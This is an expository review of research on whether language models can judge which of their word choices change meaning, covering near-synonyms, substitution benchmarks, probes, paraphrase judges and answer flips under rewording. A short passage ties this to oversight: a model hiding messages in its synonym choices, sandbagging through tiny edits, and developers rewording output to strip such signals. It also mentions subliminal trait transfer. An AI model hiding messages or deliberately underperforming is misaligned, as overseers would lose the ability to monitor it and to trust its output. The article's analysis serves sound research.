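# Can language models tell which of their own word choices carry meaning?

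## What it means for a word choice to carry meaning

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and at many steps it could have produced a different piece. Some alternatives would have changed what the text says. Others would have kept the message but changed the text that followed, and many would apparently have had no effect. Linguists have long studied how near-synonyms differ. Whether a language model can tell which of its own words make a difference is a newer question. It is also hard to pose precisely, because "make a difference" and "tell" each have several meanings, and experiments keep finding one without the other.

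### How a model writes

A language model works with pieces of text called tokens. It breaks its input into these substrings and strings them together as output (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024, *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*). A common word such as "may" is usually a single token, while a rare word can take several. An algorithm typically chooses the set of possible tokens by counting which characters often occur together, so a token doesn't have to mean anything to a reader.

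Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the inventory a probability of coming next. It does no more than that. Peyrard, Josifoski and West (2024), in *The Era of Semantic Decoding*, stress that a separate procedure, the decoding algorithm, has to turn the probabilities into text. It can take the likeliest token every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is sampling. In practice it often discards the least likely candidates before it draws. The new token joins the text, the model reads the longer text, and the cycle starts again. For an input x and an output of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

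P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every token after the first therefore depends on the ones before it, including any that came out of a random draw.

Suppose that after "The committee may approve the" a model gives "large" a probability of 1/4 and "big" a probability of 1/32 (the figures are invented). If the model then samples "large", that is a word choice, meaning a word the model wrote at a point where it gave other words a real probability. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, "large" has a surprisal of 2 bits and "big" has 5. Because the probabilities multiply, the surprisals along a passage add up. Surprisal measures how unexpected a token was, not how much it matters. An unusual synonym can have a very high surprisal without changing the substance of a sentence, and writing "will" instead of "may" can turn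 a guess into a promise even when "will" is an ordinary word to find there.

A language model computes its probabilities from intermediate numbers called activations. At each position, every layer produces a long list of these numbers, called a hidden state. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state, h, by a matrix that has one row of weights, w_a, for each token a. Token a's score is w_a · h, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Finding out what a model represents beyond what it writes requires looking at h.

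Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao et al., 2025) describes long chains of thought in which a model checks its own steps and backtracks, often writing "Wait, but". These words become part of the model's input, like any others it writes. A chain of thought therefore has content, as any text does, and also helps produce the answer.

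### Three ways for a word to matter

A word choice has a content effect if swapping the word changes the text's meaning. It has an outcome effect if the swap changes what the model goes on to write or answer, and a training effect if the swap changes the behaviour of a model later trained on the text. Any competent reader can judge a content effect, but outcome and training effects depend on the particular model, and someone usually has to test that model to find them.

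The three need not occur together. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, while in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, built 48 sentences of these two types in English, Chinese and German and had models choose between two readings of each. On one version of the task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right on 95.8% of the "told" type, where the correct answer is the noun nearest to the second verb, but on only 58.3% of the "promised" type, where the correct answer is the other noun. So in about four out of ten "promised" sentences, the model picked the reading that would have been correct for "told". In those cases, the change of verb had a content effect but apparently no outcome effect.

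A model can also benefit from training on reasoning that contains many false statements. Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 correct chains of thought, which raised its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. When they replaced 70% of the digits in the training text at random, so that the reasoning could contain lines like "1+1=3", the trained model still scored 62.0%. When they instead removed every "wait", "but" and similar keyword, it scored 63.0%. Scrambling all the digits, however, reduced the score to 2.7%. Shuffling all the reasoning steps, which leaves the wording within each step intact, reduced it to 56.1%, no better than without training. These scores cover only mathematics, and the corrupted text may have changed the model in ways that the benchmarks did not pick up.

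The reverse also happens in subliminal learning, where a model trained only on number sequences from another model can pick up that model's preference for cats, even though no reader would find any sign of cats in the numbers. However, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, find the effect fragile.

### One sentence, three swaps

Take the sentence "The committee may approve the large grant by Friday", and change one word at a time.

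Replacing "may" with "will" changes the claim. If the committee has approved nothing by Saturday, only the version with "will" was false. The tone also changes from cautious to confident, and an applicant who reads "will" might reasonably start hiring. The replacement also removes one possible meaning of "may", that the committee has permission to approve the grant.

Replacing "by" with "on" looks like a smaller change but matters nearly as much. If approval comes on Wednesday, the sentence with "by Friday" turns out true and the one with "on Friday" turns out false. The tone hardly changes, but the implication does, because "by Friday" suggests a deadline and "on Friday" suggests a meeting.

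Replacing "large" with "big" in "large grant" doesn't change the facts about the committee, the money or the date, but it has a subtler effect. In *A Corpus Study of Near-Synonyms and Their Lexicographic Representation*, Sowers-Wills collected the 30 nouns that most often follow each adjective in a 450-million-word corpus of American English. After "big", 13 of the 30 name issues or situations, such as "problem" and "mistake"; after "large", none do. Amounts and portions account for 14 of the nouns after "large" and two of those after "big". The sample is small and Sowers-Wills sorted the nouns partly by judgement, but the pattern matches everyday usage, in which people say "What's the big deal?" and not "What's the large deal?" A grant is a sum of money, so "large grant" is the expected phrase, while "big grant" sounds more conversational and slightly emphasises the grant's importance.

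That small shift could still have an outcome effect. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that models get at meaning through patterns in which words are used near each other. A model that has learned how "big" and "large" are used should give different probabilities to the next noun after each, even where a reader would take the two adjectives to mean the same thing.

Even the least important of the three swaps changes something, as linguists would expect. Absolute synonyms could replace each other in every context without changing truth, effect or meaning, and Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, judge that such pairs are very rare if they exist at all. "Groundhog" and "woodchuck" may be one. Most candidates are near-synonyms, which share a core meaning but differ in detail. A lie is a deliberate attempt to deceive, a fib is a trivial lie, and an untruth may come from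 ignorance, so a model that writes "untruth" instead of "lie" leaves out the accusation of deceit. Other pairs differ in connotation, the attitudes or associations a word carries ("skinny" and "slim"), or in register, the kind of occasion a word suits ("drunk" and "inebriated"). Still others differ only in which words they usually combine with. For example, "a daunting task" is idiomatic but "a daunting job" is not.

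Even exact synonyms tend to diverge. *The power of context* (2026), a study of near-synonyms in Hindi, notes that when a language borrows a word for something it can already name, the two words soon differ in usage or register. *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations* (2020) compared 2,216 pairs of English synonyms and found that 74.3% differed in at least one aspect of connotation. That figure depends on how many aspects one scores, and 67.5% of the pairs agreed on whether the word is positive or negative, the most basic aspect.

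This makes the idea of a content effect hard to use, because if "what the text says" includes every shade of connotation, almost every swap has a content effect and the term no longer distinguishes between swaps. Edmonds and Hirst group near-synonyms under a coarse shared meaning and separate them within the group by finer distinctions. Content effects can likewise be defined at a chosen level of detail, or grain. Replacing "large" with "big" has no content effect at the grain that matters to a grant applicant, but it might at the grain that matters to a literary translator. Any experiment on whether models can judge such swaps has to fix a grain, explicitly or implicitly.

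A series of word swaps can also change the meaning completely, even if each swap was harmless where it was checked. *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (2020) points out that near-synonymy is not transitive. "Accusation" can stand in for "charge", and "charge" for "cost", but "accusation" never means "cost".

The two swaps that substantially changed the meaning of the committee's sentence involved function words, which are short grammatical words, as opposed to content words such as "committee" and "grant". Despite the names, a function word can easily affect a sentence's content more than a content word does. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), a study of what a small model can learn from pointing at things, lists 64 words that scholars usually treat as having no perceptual meaning, among them "not", "only", "may" and "will", and contrasts them with 30 nouns like "dog" and "spoon". Nobody can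 draw "not" as they could a spoon, but adding it to a sentence reverses the claim.

The effect of "only" on a sentence's meaning depends on which word is stressed. In an example from Pasternak (2026), *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to a friend. The sentence "Mary only gave her teacher a book" is then true if "book" is stressed but false if "teacher" is stressed.

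### Three senses of "tell"

A model can tell two wordings apart in three senses. It can answer correctly when asked whether the sentences mean the same thing. It can act on the difference, so that its further text, its answers about the events or its probabilities differ where the meaning differs. Or it can encode the difference in its activations, whether or not this affects its output. These abilities are harder to study because evidence of one can't be assumed to be evidence of the others.

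Models' answers about language fairly often differ from the preferences shown by their probabilities. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that models did worse when asked about sentences than when their preferences were measured from their probabilities. A poor answer therefore did not prove that the model lacked the knowledge. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran both tests on 21 open models, using pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. Both methods gave accurate results, but they agreed only weakly on individual items, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. So even a model that does well on both tests may get different items right on each.

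Asking a model is sometimes a stronger test than comparing the probabilities it assigns. Pasternak gave 17 models 282 pairs of sentences like the ones about Mary, with the stress marked in capitals, bold or italics. Every model's probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance, while the small models did badly when asked. But the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was right up to 95.3% of the time when asked to choose between the two sentences, well above the accuracy of its probabilities. Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom produce emphasis unprompted, so they give every sentence containing it a low probability, which makes the comparison noisy. Reading such a sentence doesn't involve this problem. When Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols, the probabilities lost more accuracy than the choices did, as one would expect from this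 explanation. Pasternak loosely compares the two measures to production and comprehension in people.

To find out what a model encodes, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property from the model's hidden states. The hardest case in Lu and colleagues' experiment was "promised" sentences posed as questions to a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The model's answers gave the right person 25.0% of the time, and a probe gave the right person 90.3% of the time. On the task where the 14-billion-parameter model answered 58.3% of the "promised" sentences correctly, the probe was right on every "promised" sentence. The benchmark has only 24 sentences of that type, and the probe figures are inflated because they are the best over many layers and settings, but a gap of 65 points is still hard to attribute to chance.

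Such a gap can arise from the arithmetic of the model's last step. The model's choice between answers a and b depends only on the difference between their scores, (w_a − w_b) · h. Two hidden states can be far apart and still give the same value if they differ only in a direction at right angles to w_a − w_b. A probe can detect that difference even though it doesn't affect the model's choice. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found this early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, a research model whose hidden states separated singular from plural subjects before its output reflected the difference.

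A model can also encode information that it doesn't state. *Structured but Silent* (2026) had a model classify queries by the abilities they require, and trained probes to do the same from the model's hidden states. For 29.6% of queries, the probes got every label right and the model's stated answer did not; the reverse was true for 3.6%. The comparison favored the probes, because they were trained for the task while the model had four examples in its prompt.

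*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a hidden state, not whether the model uses it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions of cause and effect, sets a stricter standard. The readout must give the opposite answer when a minimal change to the text reverses the facts, and control readouts must stay at chance. Even meeting this standard does not show how the unmodified model gets from the information to its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) states this limit for its own probes. Correct behaviour does not prove that the model encodes the information either, since a model that always names the nearest noun will get every "told" sentence right without registering anything about the verb.

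Almost all of this evidence comes from open models, many of them small, because outsiders cannot read the activations of most commercial models and often cannot see their full probabilities. The gaps may well be narrower in the strongest systems, but there is no good reason to assume they are gone.

Which sense of "tell" matters depends on the worry. If the worry is that a model could hide a message in its choice of synonyms, it matters whether the model can find and use words that don't affect the content, not whether it can describe doing so. A model could sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability) through tiny edits only if it could identify the few words that determine its answer. A developer who has a second model reword the output to destroy any signal in the phrasing relies on that model to replace words like "large" but keep words like "may" that affect the meaning.

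## How well models judge whether one wording can replace another

Researchers can first test whether a model can judge if another word would work in someone else's sentence, which is easier than testing whether it can tell which of its own words matter. The standard test is lexical substitution, the task of replacing a word in a sentence with another that fits and keeps the meaning. Diana McCarthy proposed it in 2002 to check whether programs could pick the right sense of an ambiguous word. It covers how a word choice affects the content of a sentence, but not how it affects the outcome of using that sentence.

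### Replacing a single word

The program receives a short passage with one word marked and returns a list of substitutes, best first. In one version it comes up with the words itself, and in another it ranks a list that the researchers supply. Answers are in dictionary form ("run" for "ran"), so grammar doesn't count. The researchers then compare the list with people's choices.

Most of those choices come from three English datasets. LS07, built for a 2007 competition, has 201 target words in ten sentences each, and five annotators wrote up to three substitutes for each from memory. CoInCo, from 2014, covers all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in 2,474 passages, with six annotators offering up to five substitutes for each. In both, a substitute's score is the number of people who thought of it. Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) objected in *Swords* that this score measures how easily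 a word comes to mind rather than how well it fits. Their dataset, also called Swords, takes 1,132 target words from CoInCo and adds a thesaurus's entries to the annotators' suggestions. They asked people whether they would consider using each candidate if they were the sentence's author. Three people judged every candidate, and seven more judged any that at least one of the three had accepted. A word's score is the share of judges who said yes.

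One of their items is "My favorite thing about her is her straightforward honesty." The thesaurus entry for "straightforward" includes "easy" and "elementary", which would suit a straightforward exam, but neither got any votes here. "Sincere" and "genuine" got the most, with 80% each, although none of the six CoInCo annotators had suggested either word. "Simple" got 30%. "Honest" got 50%, even though hardly anyone would write "honest honesty", so the votes contain some noise.

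Recalling a word and judging one are quite different tasks. Of the CoInCo suggestions that Lee and colleagues put to a vote, 75.7% failed to win a majority and 28.1% won no votes. Four CoInCo annotators had suggested "kid" for "man" in "Listen, man, he's not there!", but nobody in the later vote accepted it. Part of the gap arises because CoInCo's annotators looked for words that wouldn't change the meaning, while the voters had to be willing to write the word themselves, which is a higher bar.

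All three datasets leave out function words. They could test "large" against "big" in the committee sentence, but not "may" against "will" or "by" against "on", the swaps that changed its claim. A model could therefore do very well on lexical substitution and still misjudge the function words that most affect a sentence's meaning.

Lee and colleagues score programs that come up with their own words on their ten best suggestions. Precision is the share of the ten that a majority of voters accepted. Recall is the number of accepted words among the ten, divided by the number the program could have found there. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. A new group of people scored 48.8 out of 100, and the thesaurus in its default order scored 12.0. The language model GPT-3 scored 34.6, about the same as CoInCo's annotators (34.1), who had to think of words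 unaided. These figures ignore suggestions that nobody had voted on. Counting those suggestions as errors lowers GPT-3's score to 22.7, partly because it loses credit for good words the dataset lacks, such as "precinct" for "zone".

Ranking uses a different measure, generalized average precision (GAP). Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the human scores of the words in the program's order, and let Pᵢ be the average of the first i scores. GAP adds up Pᵢ over every position that holds a word with a score above zero, then divides by the same sum for the ideal order. Suppose the candidates are "sincere" with 8 votes, "frank" with 7 and "easy" with none. The ideal order gives 8 + 7.5 = 15.5. Putting "frank" before "sincere" gives 7 + 7.5 = 14.5, or 94% of the ideal. Moving "easy" to the front of the ideal order gives 4 + 5 = 9, or 58%. A bad word at the top therefore lowers GAP much more than swapping two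 good words does.

### From masked models to prompted ones

For several years the usual tool was a masked language model such as BERT, which learns by filling in words hidden during training. If the target word is hidden, the model finds words that fit the gap but may mean something else. If the target is visible, the model tends to return another form of the same word, such as "zones" for "zone". BERT scored 10.7 with the target hidden and 15.7 with it visible under Lee and colleagues' stricter scoring. A 2019 method partly hid the target by deleting part of its numerical representation, a technique known as dropout.

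In *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) tried another compromise, called ConCat. A masked model receives the sentence twice, first intact and then with the target word hidden, and fills the gap. The intact copy provides the word's meaning, and the gap lets the model suggest a different word. A filter based on WordNet, a database of relations between words, then removes unsuitable candidates such as antonyms.

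ConCat's first suggestion matched one of the annotators' words for 21.7% of LS07 items and 34.7% of CoInCo items. The dropout method scored 16.7% and 23.5% in a version that Vladika and colleagues rebuilt because the original code was unavailable. Its inventors had reported 51.1% and 56.3%, so the comparison is weak evidence that ConCat is better.

For about half of the LS07 items, none of ConCat's top three suggestions matched any human answer. Vladika and colleagues largely blame the benchmarks, whose annotators list synonyms and omit other words that suit the context. They are partly right, but their examples also suggest other causes. For "Tara fumed", ConCat offered "raged", "complained" and "argued". The annotators had listed "rage", so this apparently counted as a miss because an inflected verb was compared with its dictionary form. If the description of the WordNet filter is literally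 accurate, the filter also removes synonyms, which would reduce matches further. Some misses are real errors, such as suggesting "much", "also" and "far" for "particularly" in a sentence about treating "physical problems, particularly chronic ones".

In a survey of 60 questions, 21 people chose between substitutes from ConCat, the dropout method and CoInCo's annotators. ConCat's substitutes received 43.8% of the choices and the annotators' received 33.0% (the shares overlap because two sources sometimes gave the same word). Most of that lead came from one of the four question types, in which people saw the original word and picked a single replacement, choosing ConCat's 61.9% of the time and the annotators' 25.4%. When people picked a single word to fill a blank without seeing the original, they chose the annotators' words slightly more often. The respondents were also close colleagues of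 the researchers, so the survey is weak evidence that ConCat's substitutes are better than human suggestions, but it does suggest that the benchmarks understate ConCat's quality.

Word substitution damages a text's topic less than its finer meaning. Vladika and colleagues used ConCat to replace every token in a set of news items and trained a classifier on the result. Its topic accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.4% for the original text. Yet the average similarity between the original and rewritten items had fallen to about 60, on a scale where identical texts score 100.

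Masked models do better when they only have to rank. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Candidate Ranking for Lexical Substitution via Holistic Sentence Semantics*, run the original sentence s and the changed sentence s′ through a model and compare the hidden states at every position:

Score(s, s′) = Σ wᵢ · cos(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ′))

f(xᵢ) joins the hidden states for token i from most of the model's layers into one vector, and the cosine measures how closely two of these vectors point in the same direction. The weight wᵢ is 1 for the target word and smaller for the others, depending on how much each influences the target. On Swords, comparing only the target word gave a GAP of 55.7, while comparing the whole sentence gave 64.4, close to the 66.2 that people reach. So some of the evidence about whether a substitute fits is in how it changes the model's representation of neighbouring words.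 If "big" replaces "large" in "large grant", for example, part of that evidence is in the representation of "grant". The human score measures how far two groups of people agree, so a method is unlikely to score much higher.

GPT-3's score is five years old, so it is weak evidence of what the models of 2026 can do. Recent work mostly uses large models as tools for proposing or judging substitutions. *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking* (2025) uses prompted models as baselines, and measures substitutions partly by the ratio between a model's score for the changed sentence and its score for the original. In *Conceptizer* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B propose synonyms for a marked word, and a third model, gpt-oss-120B, decides which to keep. Llama is instructed to give up to 15 words, including looser near-synonyms, because a stricter filter follows. In such a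 pipeline, the judging model determines how small a difference in meaning rules a word out, and its reliability matters more than the proposers' vocabulary.

### Naming what changed in a sentence

A list of acceptable words can't capture the paraphrases of a whole sentence. Wahle's doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025), gives the pair "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do," which share no words but mean much the same. Conversely, deleting only "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice. Many pairs fall in between, such as "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub," which are equivalent only if the club is a nightclub.

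Most tests require only a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't show which change determined the judgment. Paraphrase types record which operation changed which span. "Do not postpone what you seek to do" becomes "Do not delay what you seek to accomplish" through two word substitutions, "postpone" to "delay" and "do" to "accomplish". "The disaster saddened the girl" becomes "The girl was saddened by the disaster" through one change of grammatical voice that covers the whole sentence. If someone reworded the committee sentence with both "big" and "will", a yes-or-no judge could only reject the result, while a judge that used paraphrase types could also identify "will" as the problem.

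Wahle found that even advanced models struggle to break paraphrases down in this way. Training them on the types helped, and also improved their performance on related tasks. The trained models were right about plagiarism 89.6% of the time on Wikipedia text and 66.5% on scientific papers, compared with 78.4% and 55.7% for people. They were also better at spotting duplicate questions on Quora than models trained only on pairs labelled simply as paraphrases or not. But a model may detect plagiarism from traces of style unrelated to meaning, without being able to explain the paraphrase. The difficulty with breaking paraphrases down is more relevant here, because a model that can recognise a paraphrase but can't say what changed would be a poor guide to which words it could safely replace.

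### Models as judges of equivalence

Reports of how well models judge equivalence disagree widely. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) needed to know which alternative endings of a spoken sentence would have served the speaker's purpose. They had GPT-4o judge whether each version was a paraphrase of the original, and checked 400 of its judgments by hand. About 98% were correct, compared with 85% for entailment classifiers, which are smaller models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

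Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA*, got a far worse result from a different large model, Qwen3-32B. They studied systems that find an object in an image from a written query, and used several methods to generate rewordings meant to make those systems fail. They labelled 310 pairs of original and reworded queries by hand as valid or invalid. With a simple yes-or-no prompt, Qwen3-32B accepted 96% of the valid paraphrases, but only 48% of the pairs it accepted were valid. Those figures imply that it accepted about 116 of the 199 invalid pairs, for an overall accuracy of around 61%.

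Some rewordings that such judges accept read like riddles. One replaces "the sauce" with a description of a component that is neither main ingredient nor garnish and is spread over the plate in somewhat fluid form, which could also describe oil or dressing. Another replaces "the youngest person" with whoever would stand nearest the beginning if everyone lined up in order of birth. On the usual reading, that is the oldest person, so the rewording means the opposite of the original, though Zinkovich and colleagues present it as merely wordy.

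Much of the gap between 98% and 61% comes from how difficult the items were. GPT-4o generated four sets of endings for Utting and colleagues, three of them without being shown the speaker's actual ending. In their running example, the speaker says "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy". An alternative ending might be "that the meeting has been rescheduled", which is easy to reject as a substitute. If the 400 verdicts came from a similar mix, a judge that always said "no" would have scored well. The queries in *SPARTA*, by contrast, came from methods that search for rewordings close enough to pass and different enough to cause a failure.

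The two studies also mean different things by "paraphrase". The worked example in the GPT-4o judge's prompt counts "The cat jumped over the dog" and "The cat jumped over a dog" as a match. The example for generating paraphrases includes "The cat jumped over the husky" and a version in which the cat barely misses the dog. That standard is reasonable for the rough purpose of a remark on the telephone, but it allows paraphrases to add facts. Zinkovich and colleagues rejected any rewording that changed the capitalisation or the final punctuation, so some of Qwen3-32B's mistakes concern full stops rather than meaning. A more detailed prompt, a rule for punctuation and a minimum similarity score raised precision to 67%, so a third of the accepted rewordings were still invalid. Recall fell to 85%, and overall accuracy works out at about 80%.

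In a third study, an entailment classifier scored higher than a language model, in contrast to the earlier results. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, asked models which of two rewrites of a sentence contained something the original didn't support, such as a changed number, tense or name. On 119 English test items, Llama 3 70B averaged an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.86 over six prompts, and the classifier scored 0.90. The task suits an entailment classifier, which is built to detect whether one sentence follows from another. A rewrite counts as good if it follows from the original, even when it leaves something out, so "it is cold" is an acceptable version of "it is cold and wet", but "it is cold and windy" is not. Full equivalence requires each sentence to follow from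 the other, and Utting and colleagues wanted something looser still.

*PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that the definition matters. It tested Llama 3 8B on sentence pairs from ten datasets, using different definitions. When asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", the model accepted 9.3% of the pairs that weren't and missed 11.8% of those that were. When asked whether they were "semantically equivalent", it accepted only 1.2% of the non-paraphrases but missed 41.0% of the paraphrases. The second question is much safer for checking that a rewording has kept the meaning, if rejecting many good rewordings is acceptable.

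Error rates also depend on how hard the pairs are, even when the question stays the same. On pairs made by scrambling word order, where the two sentences share nearly all their words, Llama 3 8B was wrong 38% to 45% of the time, not far from guessing. It also made mistakes that are hard to explain by a strict or loose standard. Under every version of the question, it rejected the pair about the saddened girl, and it accepted a pair in which one sentence denied that a threat came from sleeper cells and the other called them the only significant threat. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may well avoid such mistakes.

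A better model can't remove the disagreement among people, though. Michail and colleagues had a semantics expert and a student label 338 pairs that earlier annotators had rated as nearly or fully equivalent. The two disagreed on 56 pairs, about one in six, and their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.63. At that level of similarity, a model that scored 98% would mostly have learned one person's standard.

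In nearly all of these experiments, the model judges finished text that someone else wrote or that the researchers assembled. The closest to an exception is Utting and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4o judged sentences it had partly written. But it saw them in a separate request, next to alternatives it had produced when prompted. In none of the experiments did researchers take a word that a model had just chosen, list the other words to which it had given a non-negligible probability, and have the model judge which of them would have meant the same thing.

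## When wording that should not matter changes a model's answer

A model that correctly judges "large grant" and "big grant" to mean the same thing may still answer a question differently depending on which phrase it contains. Paraphrase invariance means giving the same answer to inputs that differ in wording but not in meaning. Researchers usually measure it by the flip rate, the share of cases in which a change of wording changes the model's answer. If f(x) is the answer to input x, and x′ is a rewording of x, then over N pairs

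flip rate = (number of pairs where f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)) / N

When a model's answer changes between two inputs that mean the same thing, this is close to an outcome effect without a content effect. The difference is that the changed words are in the input, and the model didn't choose them.

A flip rate of zero isn't always good, because a model that answers "yes" to everything never flips. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests decision models, which give a probability to each option on a fixed list. In one test item, a product's price plus shipping must be under 500.84 kronor. The total is 500.83 in one version of the product record and 500.85 in the other. Perplexity Decider, one of the models, gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 for the first and 0.84 for the second, so it accepted both. A test of invariance therefore needs a companion test in which the meaning changes and the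 answer should change too.

### Steady scores, changed answers

Most of Zhuang and colleagues' items come in groups like this one. A model's pair accuracy is the share of groups in which it gets every item right. They also tried several changes that should not affect the answer, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing the question and adding irrelevant sentences. For eight of their thirteen kinds of task, a language model also rewrote the whole case as an e-mail, ticket or memo, with every fact checked.

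Across eleven models, none of these changes moved pair accuracy by more than 2.2 points. But the natural rewording changed between 5.8% and 20.7% of individual answers. Nimble 9B had the most changed answers, though its pair accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Zhuang and colleagues reran three of the models on the original inputs and got the same answers, so randomness doesn't explain the changes for at least those three.

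The accuracy score stays steady because changes from wrong to right offset most of the changes from right to wrong. When the options were reordered, Kev 27B changed 4.9% of its answers. It went from right to wrong on 2.0% of items and from wrong to right on 1.5%, so its accuracy fell by half a point, about a tenth of the share of answers that changed.

However, the models that flipped most were often close to guessing. On a slightly revised version of the test, Nimble got 18.3% of groups fully right, and random guessing would get 16.1%. Perplexity Decider got 70.1% right, and the rewording had changed only 6.4% of its answers. A model that rates two options almost equally can switch after a small change in wording, so part of the flip rate reflects difficulty with the task. The rewording experiments also used the first version of the items, and Zhuang and colleagues later revised ten of the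 thirteen task types, partly because some wording was ambiguous or artificial.

### What a flip has to beat

Some models change their answers even when the input stays the same. SL-27B AutoThink, a decision model that writes out reasoning when it is unsure, changed 5.6% of its answers on a second run, while its pair accuracy moved by 0.3 points. For such a model, a 5% flip rate after rewording would be little evidence that the new wording caused the changes.

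Sensitivity to wording also makes it hard to measure the effect of one particular change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence of each question, with the gender left alone, changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate is not good evidence of gender bias. The paraphrase rate is more relevant here, though it may include some answers that would have changed on a rerun.

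Yang and colleagues propose comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one of the same size. They measure the share of tokens the targeted edit changes, then have a language model paraphrase the original text while changing about the same share, aiming to get within half a percentage point in up to 50 attempts. Size matters because paraphrases that change more tokens also flip more answers. When Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. As a simpler baseline, Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence at the start, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." They also ran unchanged prompts ten times each to measure the models' randomness.

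Counting flips misses any shift that doesn't cross the line between two answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the full probabilities, P before the edit and Q after it, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With M as the average of P and Q,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log(Q(k)/M(k))

where k runs over the possible answers. The result is zero when P and Q are identical. For each prompt, they subtract the divergence that the harmless paraphrase causes from the one that the targeted edit causes, and then test whether the average difference is above zero.

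They applied this to an earlier dataset of 100 clinical cases with edits to gender and tone. The edits had a larger effect than the paraphrase in only 5 of 120 tests. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than the model's randomness would produce, but 12 of those 14 were not found to have a larger effect than the paraphrase. If they had controlled only for randomness, they would have attributed effects to gender or tone that a similar amount of rewording could also produce.

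The method can detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender flipped 87% of the answers from one Llama model and 96% from another. It can still miss some, because 100 cases is a small sample and any paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the threshold for detecting an effect too high.

When a study tests harmless rewording itself, rewording the prompt has to change the model's answer more often than rerunning the identical prompt does. Someone also has to check that each paraphrase kept the original meaning.

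### Reworded maths problems

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, reworded 677 school maths problems in ways that should not affect the answer. They either gave the characters new names or reformatted the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip only when a model solved the original problem but failed the reworded one. Mistral-7B flipped on 45.1% of the problems, Llama-3-8B on 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B on 28.8%. New names caused flips in 18% to 27% of cases, depending on the model, and reformatted numbers caused them in 40% to 63%.

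These rates are surprisingly high. Mistral, whose rate was 63%, must have solved at least 63% of those problems in their original form and at most 37% after the dollar sign was written out. A fault in extracting the final answers could produce the same pattern, and Han and colleagues report neither reruns nor the flips from wrong to right that would help rule it out. The models always chose the most likely token, which removes most of the randomness, but they are small and old by late-2026 standards.

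To find where in each model the new wording changes the answer, Han and colleagues took 60 flipped problems per model and copied hidden states from the run on the original problem into the run on the variant, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two differed. This restored the correct answer for 43 of Llama's problems, three of Mistral's and none of Qwen's. So in Llama the effect of the new wording can usually be undone at a single layer, while in the other two models it is apparently more spread out.

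### Reworded instructions for judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's output, so an inconsistent grader can distort a study's results. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) collected instructions for several kinds of grading and had Claude 3 Opus reword each four times. Five models then graded material from 12 datasets with every version. When the models received identical instructions five times, their grades agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89. Across the original instructions and their four rewordings, kappa averaged about 0.40.

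People's answers also vary when their instructions are reworded, but apparently less than models' answers do. Ten hired annotators who worked from the same rewordings had an agreement score of 0.80 by kappa, but only 0.63 by a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

The rewordings are not perfect paraphrases. One version asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a stricter standard. Annotators rated how well the prompts matched in the task they asked for, and the average score was 76 out of 100. Some of the disagreement between grades may therefore be a reasonable response to differences in what the prompts ask.

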